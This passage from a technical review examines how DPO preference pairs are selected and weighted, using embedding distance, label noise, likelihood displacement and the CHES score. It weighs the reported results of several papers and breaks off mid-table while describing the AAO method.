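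agreement = (1 − e)(1 − g) + e·g

With e = 20% and g = 10%, agreement is 74%. It falls to 65% if the label error rate rises to 31%, or if that rate stays at 20% and GPT-4's error rate rises to 25%. GPT-4 probably makes more mistakes on close pairs, as people do, because the responses differ less. So the test cannot show how much of the drop comes from worse labels.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that close pairs are more often ambiguous. Two reasonable judges disagree about them more often, whichever judge is wrong. That may be enough for deciding which pairs to pay for, but not for deciding which existing labels to discard, because a label that differs from GPT-4's may still be correct.

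Sorting by similarity is also limited because similarity takes no account of the labels. At worst, one would expect it to find pairs whose labels are effectively random, with agreement near 50%. Embeddings of the two texts alone could not have identified the mostly reversed labels that Wang and colleagues found with reward models.

### How the models were trained

Before DPO, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on the chosen responses in the training data and used the result as the reference model. They then ran DPO for one epoch on the close half, the distant half or a random half, testing the model on about 1,500 held-out pairs throughout training.

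The fine-tuning step used chosen responses from the entire training set. All three runs start from the same model, so the comparison is fair. But a developer who had labelled only the distant half would not know which responses in the other half were chosen, so the experiment uses more labels than the selection rule is supposed to need. Zhang and colleagues point out that this step could use responses from outside the preference data, which would remove the problem, but they did not do this.

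They also do not compare training on the distant half with training on all the data. They trained on the complete dataset once, to see how embeddings change during training, but report no margins or win rates from that run. The HH-RLHF results therefore do not show whether to discard labels people have already given.

### Margins and the claimed saving in labels

On the held-out pairs, models trained on the distant half had larger DPO margins and lower losses than those trained on the random half. Models trained on the close half did worse than both. Zhang and colleagues report this order for all three base models, on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data.

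The experiments use both average margin and loss because a large average margin doesn't guarantee a low loss. Margins of 4 and −2 average 1 and have an average loss of 1.07, while two margins of 0.5 have a lower average loss of 0.47. The loss heavily penalises confident errors, so it is useful that the two measures agree here.

Still, larger margins do not have to come from better labels. To a first approximation, one DPO step with learning rate η raises the margin of the pair it trains on by

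η β² σ(−m) ‖g‖²

where m is the current margin and g is the difference between the gradients of log π(y⁺|x) and log π(y⁻|x). When two responses are nearly alike, their gradients mostly cancel and g is small. A close pair then moves the model less than a distant pair, even if both labels are perfect. Models trained on distant pairs may have larger margins partly because they have in effect taken bigger steps. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, as the usual ones for language models do, would remove some of this effect but probably not all of it.

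The rewards recorded during training also call for caution, because a larger margin in these runs does not mean that the model became more likely to write the chosen responses. The implicit reward of a response is β times its log ratio. Zhang and colleagues found that both the chosen and the rejected responses had lower rewards after training on distant pairs than after training on close ones. The margins were still larger, so the rewards of the rejected responses must have fallen further.

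The main claim, that selecting distant pairs saves 28% to 65% of labels, comes from the margin curves. Zhang and colleagues drew a dashed line at the level reached by training on the random half and looked for the point where the distant-half curve crossed it. If the curve crosses after 35% of the training examples, the saving is 65%, which would mean labelling about 7,400 of the 21,000 pairs in a half. The "up to 65%" in the abstract is the best case.

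This way of reading the curves can turn a small difference in margin into a large saving in training. Suppose the random-half margin follows 1 − e^(−3t), where t is the fraction of training completed, so that it ends at 0.95. A curve that is 10% higher throughout reaches 0.95 at t = 0.66, which counts as a saving of 34%. The same difference in height gives a larger saving when the curves are flatter, and these are nearly flat by the end of training.

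The measurements are also coarse, because Zhang and colleagues tested Phi-1.5 and Pythia 2.8B only every 3,000 training examples, about a seventh of a run. They tested Llama 2 7B every 1,000. For the two smaller models, a reduction in labels estimated from the curve could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. The curves show margins, so the claim is about how many labels it takes to reach a given margin, and nobody judged the responses of a model trained on 35% of the labels.

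### Win rates on HH-RLHF

As a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues had each DPO-trained model answer 100 prompts. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from the fine-tuned model it was trained from. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answer.

| Data and model | Random half | Close half | Distant half | Distant minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Phi-1.5 | 54 | 53 | 55 | +1 |
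| Harmlessness, Pythia 2.8B | 64 | 65 | 69 | +5 |
| Harmlessness, Llama 2 7B | 67 | 66 | 72 | +5 |
| Helpfulness, Phi-1.5 | 71 | 72 | 76 | +5 |
| Helpfulness, Pythia 2.8B | 71 | 66 | 72 | +1 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 7B | 76 | 78 | 80 | +4 |

Models trained on the distant half beat those trained on the random half in all six comparisons, by 1 to 5 points. Models trained on the close half beat those trained on the random half in three comparisons and lose in three. They trail by half a point on average, because of one large loss with Pythia on helpfulness. On this evidence, training on the close half did little or no harm to the finished models, although it clearly reduced their margins.

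Zhang and colleagues give the 90% margin of error as 0.0074, or 0.74 percentage points, which looks like a misplaced decimal. A win rate from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.045, and multiplying that by 1.645 gives a margin of 0.074, or 7.4 points. A 5-point lead would be decisive under the printed margin but is not under the corrected one.

The margin of error for a difference between two win rates is even larger, because both rates have errors. It is about 10 points if the two sets of judgements are independent. If both models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt is more precise, but a 5-point lead would still be unconvincing unless they had the same result on more than 90 of the 100 prompts. That is unlikely when both models write free text and the judge is somewhat inconsistent.

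Pooling the six comparisons strengthens the evidence a little. The distant half leads the random half by 3.5 points on average, with a 90% margin of about 4.3 points if all the judgements are independent. The distant half also leads in all six comparisons, which would have a 1 in 64 chance if the two halves were equally good. That figure overstates the evidence, because the three models trained on overlapping data and probably answered the same prompts. If the 100 helpfulness prompts happened to suit the distant half, its scores would rise for all three models.

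GPT-4 could also declare a tie, which makes one of the six leads disappear. On helpfulness, Pythia won 72 and lost 27 after training on the distant half, and won 71 and lost 26 after training on the random half. Wins minus losses come to 45 in both cases. (The paper states that the distant half always had the lowest loss rate, which isn't quite true here.)

So the win rates lean towards distant pairs, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 8 points.

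### SHP-2, where every rule uses the same prompts

On HH-RLHF, the different prompts in the two halves might explain the results, but they cannot explain the results on SHP-2. There, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 11,000 prompts and compared all four selection rules. The margins with Llama 2 7B were as follows.

| Rule | Margin | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid pair | 3.65 | +15% |
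| Most distant pair | 3.28 | +3% |
| Random pair | 3.18 | |
| Closest pair | 2.85 | −10% |

Distance also matters on shared prompts, at least for margins, but more distance does not always seem to be better. Choosing the closest pair lowers margins more than choosing the most distant pair raises them, and the centroid rule does better than both.

A prompt with three responses has three pairs, which can be labelled closest, middle and most distant. Random selection picks each a third of the time. If each kind of pair contributed independently to the average, the figures for the random, closest and most distant rules would imply a margin of about 3.41 for the middle pairs, slightly higher than for the most distant ones. The assumption is crude, but the estimate suggests that the benefit comes from avoiding the closest pair.

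The centroid result is still unexpectedly high. With three responses, the rule effectively chooses at random between the middle and most distant pairs, so on the same assumption its margin should be about 3.35. The remaining 0.3 may be ordinary variation between training runs, or the program's way of breaking ties may have favoured better comments.

A similar pattern appears with two other losses, SLiC and IPO, which train on the same kind of pairs as DPO but penalise wrong rankings differently. With SLiC the margins were 1.48 for distant pairs, 1.33 for random ones and 0.92 for close ones. With IPO they were 1.43, 1.35 and 0.96. The effect therefore isn't peculiar to the DPO formula. (The table's title says that these figures are for SHP-2, but the text beside it says HH-RLHF helpfulness.)

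Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge Phi-1.5's answers to 100 SHP-2 prompts. The centroid rule had the highest win rate, and the most-distant-pair rule had the lowest loss rate. The sample is the same size as for HH-RLHF, so small differences between the rules are just as unreliable here.

Label errors may explain little of the SHP-2 results. The labels come from vote totals, so no annotator could have confused two similar comments, and the 1.5 threshold on vote ratios should already have removed many near-ties.

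The explanation could still hold if close pairs on SHP-2 are noisier despite the vote filter. Two nearly identical comments ought to get similar scores, so if one has far more votes, the reason may well be that someone posted it earlier. The filter would keep such a pair, and its label would be close to random. Comments in distant pairs have more real reasons to differ in votes. This is a guess about Reddit, and checking it would require the comments' posting times.

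### A similar rule without human labels

Selection by embeddings has also been tested with labels from a model, where human error plays no part. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, generated up to 128 responses to each prompt and chose two of them for labelling. Their method, AEPO, looks for responses that are representative of the whole set but different from each other. For two responses, the score it maximises comes down to

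s(y₁) + s(y₂) − λ × u(y₁, y₂)

Here u is the cosine similarity between two responses, and s is a response's average similarity to all the others. The first two terms favour typical responses. Jinnai and Honda treat typicality as a sign of quality, because a response that resembles many other samples is less likely to be an outlier. The last term penalises pairs of similar responses, and the diversity weight λ sets the strength of that penalty.

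With λ = 0, the rule picks the two most typical responses, which tend to be near copies. In one of the paper's examples, a request to paraphrase a sentence about cold weather, the chosen and rejected responses are identical. The two gradients in a DPO step then cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the label. With a very large λ, the rule becomes the most-distant-pair rule.

For three responses, the two approaches are closely related. If T is the sum of the three similarities, the score of a pair is T/3 + (1/3 − λ)u. The highest-scoring pair is therefore the most distant one when λ is above 1/3 and the closest one when λ is below 1/3. Typicality affects the choice only when there are more than three responses.

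When there are more than two responses to choose from, AEPO's average-similarity term protects against bad outliers. Suppose response A has an average similarity of 0.7 to the rest, a sensible response B has 0.65, and a garbled response C has 0.3, and that A's similarity is 0.5 with B and 0.3 with C. The most-distant-pair rule would rank AC above AB. AEPO scores AB at 1.35 − 0.5λ and AC at 1 − 0.3λ, so it ranks AC higher only if λ is above 1.75.

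Jinnai and Honda trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. One reward model supplied the labels, and two others, Eurus and PairRM, judged the trained model against the model before DPO. The random baselines used nucleus sampling, in which the model draws each token from only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. Every method in the table had two labelled responses per prompt, and the figures are averages of three runs.

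| How the pair was chosen | Win rate by Eurus | Win rate by PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 0.8 | 57.9% | 56.2% |
| Random, p = 0.9 | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| Random, p = 1.0 | 57.5% | 56.2% |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | 60.3% | 56.4% |
| AEPO, λ = 1.0 | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| AEPO, λ = 2.0 | 59.8% | 57.4% |

With Eurus as the judge, AEPO with λ = 1 beats random sampling at p = 0.9, the setting that generated AEPO's own candidates, by 3.2 points, and the best random baseline by 2.4 points. With PairRM as the judge, the leads are 1.4 and 0.8 points. Repeated runs with the same settings had standard deviations of up to about a point, which also suggests how much training alone might change the single win rates on HH-RLHF.

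Without the diversity term, the results are worse than random according to both judges. Adding more diversity once there is some changes little, as the results for λ = 0.5, 1 and 2 differ by at most half a point under Eurus and one point under PairRM. This resembles the SHP-2 result, where avoiding the closest pair mattered more than finding the most distant one.

Fewer human errors cannot explain the gain, because a reward model supplied all the labels, and it gives the same pair the same label every time. Something else about more diverse pairs must help. However, this model can rank responses differently from the reward models used to evaluate the result. Their rankings probably differ most for responses of similar quality, so close pairs may have had more labels that were wrong by the evaluation models' standards.

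AEPO's gain was larger on harmlessness than on helpfulness when Jinnai and Honda repeated the experiment on 5,000 prompts from each part of HH-RLHF, with new responses from Mistral. On harmlessness, AEPO raised the Eurus win rate from 68.3% to 71.6% and the PairRM win rate from 67.5% to 68.8%. On helpfulness, AEPO was 0.6 points ahead of random sampling under Eurus and 1.2 points behind under PairRM. They hypothesise that harmlessness benefits more from a varied set of responses.

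The trained models in these experiments also allow an estimate of how many labels AEPO saves. Jinnai and Honda also tried West-of-N, in which the annotator scores N responses per prompt and DPO uses the best and the worst. With four scored responses per prompt, twice as many as AEPO used, West-of-N had a win rate of 61.4% measured by Eurus and 59.3% measured by PairRM in a single run. AEPO achieved about three quarters of West-of-N's improvement over random sampling at p = 0.9 when measured by Eurus, and about two fifths when measured by PairRM, without using more labels than random sampling. With 128 scored responses per prompt, West-of-N reached 67.3% and 64.2%, so embeddings do not replace annotator scores of response quality.

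With AEPO, selecting pairs from 128 responses for all the training data took about 46 hours on a small graphics processor, not counting the time to generate the responses. This costs little compared with human labels, but it takes much more computation than the three or four embeddings per prompt that SHP-2 required.

### Better labels or better chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why contrast between responses helps. It argues that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the chosen response, and that a large contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response.

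Their theory treats the chosen responses to a prompt as draws from one distribution, π⁺, and the rejected ones as independent draws from another, π⁻. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y|x) ∝ ( π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x) )^(1/β) × π₀(y|x)

DPO starts from the reference model π₀ and raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio between the two distributions is 1 everywhere and DPO changes nothing. Very similar pairs come close to this case. Once the distributions clearly differ, making the rejected responses even worse mostly changes the ratio for texts the model would almost never write.

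To test this, Pan and colleagues ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They scored the trained models with a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 41,600 prompts after filtering, they first kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The score rose from 25.8 with a low-quality chosen response to 36.5 with the best available. They then kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, and the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

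In that comparison, pairs with a better chosen response also have a larger reward gap, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7 to 9 points. With identical chosen responses, increasing the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points in one dataset, and increasing it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8 points in another.

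This could explain the advantage of distant pairs without any reference to annotators. The better of two responses scores half the reward gap above their average. If distant pairs have larger gaps and the same average quality, their better responses are better than those in close pairs. The label then has to pick out the right one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected reward of the chosen response, measured from the pair's average, is

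(gap/2) × tanh(gap/2)

For a gap of 0.5 this is 0.06, and the label error rate is 38%. For a gap of 2 it is 0.76, and the error rate is 12%. The larger gap gives both a better chosen response and a more reliable label, so an experiment that only compares close and distant pairs cannot show which of the two improves the model.

AEPO raises the same problem. Jinnai and Honda found that its pairs were more diverse than random pairs and had higher average rewards, so the chosen responses were probably better.

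One could check this on SHP-2 without new labels or training. Each prompt has two or three usable pairs, and the chosen response is the top-voted comment whenever the selected pair contains that comment. With three responses and no missing pairs, a randomly selected pair includes it two thirds of the time. If the centroid and most-distant-pair rules include it more often and the closest-pair rule less often, part of the difference in margins comes from the chosen comments being better. If all the rules include it equally often, Pan and colleagues' explanation is much weaker for this dataset.

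Their experiments do not rule out an effect of label errors either. A reward model ranked the responses, so the labels always matched the quality scores and there was no label noise for a larger gap to reduce. With real annotators, a larger gap might add more than the 0.8 to 1.4 points they measured. Isolating the effect of label errors would require training twice on the same close and distant pairs, once with a single annotator's labels and once with careful labels from several people. If the advantage of distant pairs shrinks with the careful labels, the difference is the part due to label errors.

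A bias in the judge, GPT-4, could also explain the win rates on HH-RLHF. Jinnai and Honda list a bias towards long answers among the known faults of models such as GPT-4. A short reply and a full answer will often form a distant pair. If annotators usually preferred the full answer, a model trained on distant pairs would learn to write more, and GPT-4 might then prefer its responses for their length. The average length of each model's answers would show whether this happened.

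## Why near-identical pairs can harm training even when labelled correctly

Pairs of similar responses can harm training even when every label is correct. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, always labelling a refusal as preferred over a compliant answer. Both models refused less often afterwards. The damage came mostly from pairs whose responses were too similar.

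### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 10% and the rejected one 5%, and training lowers these to 5% and 1%. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.092 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.648. Raising the chosen response to 25% while leaving the rejected one at 5% would give the same loss. But in the first case, nine percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

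During direct preference optimisation, the average log probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as a rewording of the chosen one, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses.

The gradients show when the chosen response will fall. Write g⁺ for the gradient of log π(y⁺|x) and g⁻ for the gradient of log π(y⁻|x). One small DPO step with learning rate η changes the log probability of the chosen response by about

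η β σ(−m) × ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

The first term in the bracket comes from raising the chosen response's probability, and the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. The chosen response loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Near-duplicates can do harm because their gradients are similar but unequal, whereas the gradients of exact duplicates cancel.

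A response that the model already predicts confidently has a small gradient. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, as Zhang and colleagues did in *REAL*, should therefore make their probability more likely to fall during DPO. But this displacement doesn't require prior fine-tuning, since Razin and colleagues also observed it in models trained without that step.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

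In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say such a thing. They first fine-tuned each model on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

When they trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Gemma-2B it fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", went from 0.98 to 0.39 on "Sure", with gains for "Maybe", "No" and "Never". (These are the largest falls between any two points in training, so they are not always falls from the starting value.)

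The swing to the opposite answer can be temporary. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average in OLMo-1B. After 100 steps, most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens from "No" but mean the same thing. Without the initial fine-tuning, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and no opposite answer was among the tokens that gained the most.

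The harm comes from how the model's final layer scores tokens. Each token's score is the inner product of its vector W with the current hidden state h, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). This also changes every other token's score, by an amount that depends on how well that token's vector lines up with this direction.

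In a made-up two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for how negative a word is and the second for how mild it is. The hidden state starts at (1, 2), and training adds W(No) − W(Never) = (−1, 1), moving it to (0, 3).

| Token | Vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 4 | 72% | 3 | 49% |
| Never | (3, 0) | 3 | 27% | 0 | 2% |
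| Yes | (−2, 1) | 0 | 1% | 3 | 49% |

The margin of "No" over "Never" is now much wider, as intended. But both words are negative, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes "No" a refusal. The difference points towards milder, less negative words, and "Yes" lies further in that direction than "No" does. Halfway through the move, the probability of "No" has risen to 79%, because "No" first gains the probability that "Never" loses. Real training runs with Gemma-2B had a similar early rise.

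Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for a single pair of one-token responses. The chosen token's probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger the inner product of the two responses' token vectors, and the more closely the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference W(chosen) − W(rejected). In their models, the part of this difference at right angles to W(chosen) was longer than the part along it, so tokens unrelated to the chosen one could gain probability. They also prove that displacement in this setting requires the hidden state h to change, because the chosen token's probability can never fall when only the token vectors change.

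### The CHES score

Responses with many tokens have many hidden states, and their similarity matters as well. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the chosen response's hidden states, h⁺₁ + h⁺₂ + …, with one term per token. Each h⁺ₖ is the last-layer hidden state after the model has processed the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the chosen response, and the model uses it to predict token k. S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The dot is an inner product, and ‖S⁺‖² is the squared length of S⁺. A higher score means the pair is more similar and predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

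The formula has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with S⁺ and S⁻ in place of g⁺ and g⁻. Razin and colleagues derive the formula by considering very small training steps on a single pair and assuming that training can adjust every hidden state freely. This assumption is a simplification, because all the hidden states in a real model depend on the same weights.

The derivation uses the model's prediction error at each position. This is a vector with an entry for every token in the vocabulary: one minus the predicted probability for the token that actually comes next, and minus the predicted probability for every other token. The gradient of a response's log probability with respect to the token vectors is a sum over positions, in which each term multiplies the prediction error by the hidden state. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore a double sum,

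Σₖ Σⱼ αₖⱼ (hₖ·hⱼ)

where αₖⱼ is the inner product of the prediction errors at positions k and j and lies between −2 and 2.

According to the full theorem, the chosen response's log probability changes at a rate equal to a positive factor times the sum of four terms:

- a term that is never negative
- a term for the responses' first tokens, as in the "No" and "Never" case
- minus the double sum that pairs the chosen response's positions with the rejected one's
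- plus the double sum that pairs the chosen response's positions with one another

Setting every α to 1 turns the two double sums into S⁺·S⁻ and ‖S⁺‖², and their difference is the CHES score.

This last step is approximate. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, only a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. A token that the model predicts almost perfectly should also hardly count, because its prediction error is near zero, but CHES includes its hidden state in full. The support for the score therefore comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

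### How CHES relates to cosine similarity

The sums grow with the length of the responses, which biases the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the two responses' hidden states were positive. A long rejected response adds more positive terms to S⁺·S⁻ and raises the score. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, while low-scoring pairs tended to have a longer chosen response.

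The length-normalised version replaces each sum with an average. With a⁺ and a⁻ for the average hidden states of the two responses, it is

a⁺·a⁻ − ‖a⁺‖²

If both averages have the same length R and the cosine between them is c, this becomes

R²c − R² = R²(c − 1)

The score then rises linearly with cosine similarity, from −2R² for opposite vectors to 0 for identical ones. If R is also the same for every pair in the dataset, sorting by CHES or by cosine similarity gives the same order. Otherwise the orders can differ, as these two-dimensional examples show.

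| Chosen average a⁺ | Rejected average a⁻ | Cosine | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | −1 |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 | −25 |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 1 | 25 |
| (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 1 | −50 |

In the first two rows, all the vectors have length 5, and the more similar pair has the higher CHES score. The last two rows contain the same pair of responses with the label reversed. The cosine is 1 in both rows, but one has the highest CHES score in the table and the other has the lowest.

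So CHES needs to know which response was chosen, and a developer cannot use it directly to decide which pairs to label. The formula suggests a way round this. Adding the scores for the two possible labels gives

2 a⁺·a⁻ − ‖a⁺‖² − ‖a⁻‖² = −‖a⁺ − a⁻‖²

If each response is equally likely to win, the expected score is minus half the squared distance between the averages. A developer could therefore choose the two responses whose averages are farthest apart before anyone labels them. This rule is close to the most-distant-pair rule in *REAL*, but it also takes the vectors' lengths into account. It is derived only from the algebra, and Razin and colleagues did not test it.

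Zhang and colleagues embed each response without the prompt, while CHES uses the hidden states the model computes for the response with the prompt in context, because DPO will change those states. The CHES score therefore has to come from the model about to be trained, not from a separate sentence encoder.

### Which pairs lower the chosen response

To test the score, Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES. They took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a model on each subset for one epoch, repeating this three times per subset, and measured how the log probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

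On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets matched the theory. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Results on AlpacaFarm and with the IPO loss were similar.

Two simpler measures failed the same test: edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, and the inner product of the hidden states after each response's final token. At almost every percentile of either measure, the chosen responses gained probability, and the few decreases were small.

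The cosine similarity of averaged hidden states, which *REAL* uses, was not among the measures tested. The failure of the final-token inner product does not show that this measure would fail too, because the final token's state can miss what an average over all tokens captures. The success of CHES does not show that cosine would work either. The experiment used CHES without length normalisation, so part of its success may come from response length, which cosine ignores. Comparing CHES with the plain difference in length would have shown how much.

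The results in *REAL* give some reason to doubt that cosine would have passed. Zhang and colleagues found lower rewards for chosen responses after training on distant pairs than on close ones. If close pairs by cosine were the main cause of displacement, training on close pairs should have produced the lower rewards. The result might have arisen because their runs used about 40 times as many pairs, because distant pairs tend to produce larger training steps, or because they measured rewards on held-out pairs instead of the training pairs. Even so, *REAL* does not show that dropping close pairs by cosine prevents displacement.

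The problem should also affect held-out data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that a model gave the chosen responses in a test set lower probability after preference training than before. It names similarity between the chosen and rejected responses as an important cause.

Training on one pair can also interfere with others, and a score computed for each pair separately will miss this. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that training on a pair from one prompt can lower the probability of another prompt's chosen token, even when that token appears in neither of the pair's responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect in text, where training on one pair changed the probabilities of responses with similar meanings in other pairs. It suggests that this "semantic spillover" may cause displacement.

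### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Displacement matters most when the probability moves to something harmful. Razin and colleagues studied such a case using SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type.

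The models already refused so often that over 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. One was labelled chosen and the other rejected, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. This resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and the result was similar.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
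| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on test prompts dropped by similar amounts. Label errors are unlikely to explain the drop, because breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so it hardly mattered which of the two refusals was called better. The refusal rate fell whether training used only pairs of two refusals or only pairs of two non-refusals.

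Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Training on these prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. Beyond 15%, refusal rates fell again.

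The cutoff is strict because few pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. If Llama refused at the overall rate of 74.4%, and refused both times on more than 70% of prompts, then fewer than 9% of prompts can have had one of each. These mixed pairs can make up most of the data if the filter keeps 5% of pairs, but not if it keeps 50%. The right cutoff will be very different in a dataset where most pairs contrast. The mixed pairs could also have been found from the judge model's marks, without embeddings.

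These experiments were small. After removing unsuitable prompts and setting aside a test set, about 370 prompts remained for training, so the 5% filter kept about 18 pairs. At the stated batch size of 32, one epoch on these pairs is a single update, compared with about 12 on the full set. So little training gives a model little chance to get worse, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the refusal rates rose. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would have separated the effect of fewer updates from the effect of which pairs the filter kept. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate that gave stable training, which may have made the damage worse.

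A further comparison used pairs built from human-labelled responses by many different models, with a refusal as the chosen response and a compliant answer as the rejected one. Training raised the probability of the chosen responses, and the refusal rate did not drop. This supports the general advice to train on clearly different responses, though these runs also used a learning rate five times lower.

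### Tests of CHES filtering on general instructions

Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful, and they leave open whether filtering by CHES helps with ordinary instructions. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* by training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and scoring it with AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate corrected for length | Raw win rate |
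|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO plus a term that raises the chosen response | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

The model did worse with filtering, and worst with the stricter filter. The raw win rate for plain DPO has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the drop from keeping 90% of the pairs could be chance, but the drop from keeping 50% probably isn't. The comparison shows that using CHES to discard half of the labelled pairs was a poor choice on this dataset, but without a run on a random half, it doesn't show that CHES selects bad pairs.

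Two other changes to the loss that aim to protect the chosen response, DPOP and Cal-DPO, also had lower win rates than plain DPO. Poor tuning might explain this, or displacement may be mostly benign on open-ended instructions, where probability lost by the chosen response can shift to other acceptable responses. Mathematics is different because almost all alternatives to a correct response are wrong. Razin and colleagues point out that earlier studies often found that DPO weakened performance on mathematics and reasoning tests.

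*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) suggests that spreading probability away from the chosen responses is part of learning to follow varied instructions. The model would have to distribute its probability more broadly than the reference model did, so the chosen responses, which are often among the reference model's likeliest, would lose some. The link to instruction-following is a hypothesis, but it would explain why models can improve while the chosen responses become less likely.

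Pang and colleagues also argue that difficult pairs are worth keeping. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs with a clear gap between the two responses' ratings, then fine-tunes on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. It had by far the highest win rates in the table. However, MixDPO sorts pairs by quality as estimated by language models, so its success does not show that pairs with similar embeddings should be treated the same way. Sorting by embedding distance instead gave a length-corrected win rate of 8.75%, slightly below plain DPO, and a raw win rate of 19.13%, slightly above it.

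Another objection is the time it takes to compute CHES. On eight H100 GPUs, Pang and colleagues took 50 minutes to compute it for about 60,000 pairs and about 40 minutes to train on all of them. The score needs only one forward pass over the data and no gradients, so a more efficient program could presumably compute it in less time than training takes.

More recent work has tended to keep the data and change the training method. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the DPO objective under which the chosen response does not lose probability in this way. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts the CHES finding but argues that similar pairs may still contain useful information that a margin-based loss cannot use safely.

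### Reweighting the words that two responses share

Dropping a close pair also discards the few words that differ between its responses, and the annotator may have chosen based on those words. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO; Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps every pair but gives little weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response.

The argument starts from tokens that appear in both responses, which DPO tries to make more likely in one and less likely in the other. If the contexts are alike, these two effects mostly cancel, so the shared text adds little useful signal. Exact cancellation would do no harm, so any damage must come from imperfect cancellation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs more work.

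AAO takes each token's vector from the model's input layer and compares it with the vector of every token in the other response. The highest cosine, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the token's similarity S. Two thresholds, a and b, with a above b, then set its weight:

| Similarity | Name for the token | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| S above a | ambiguous | (1 − S)² |
| S between b and a | transitional | 1 |
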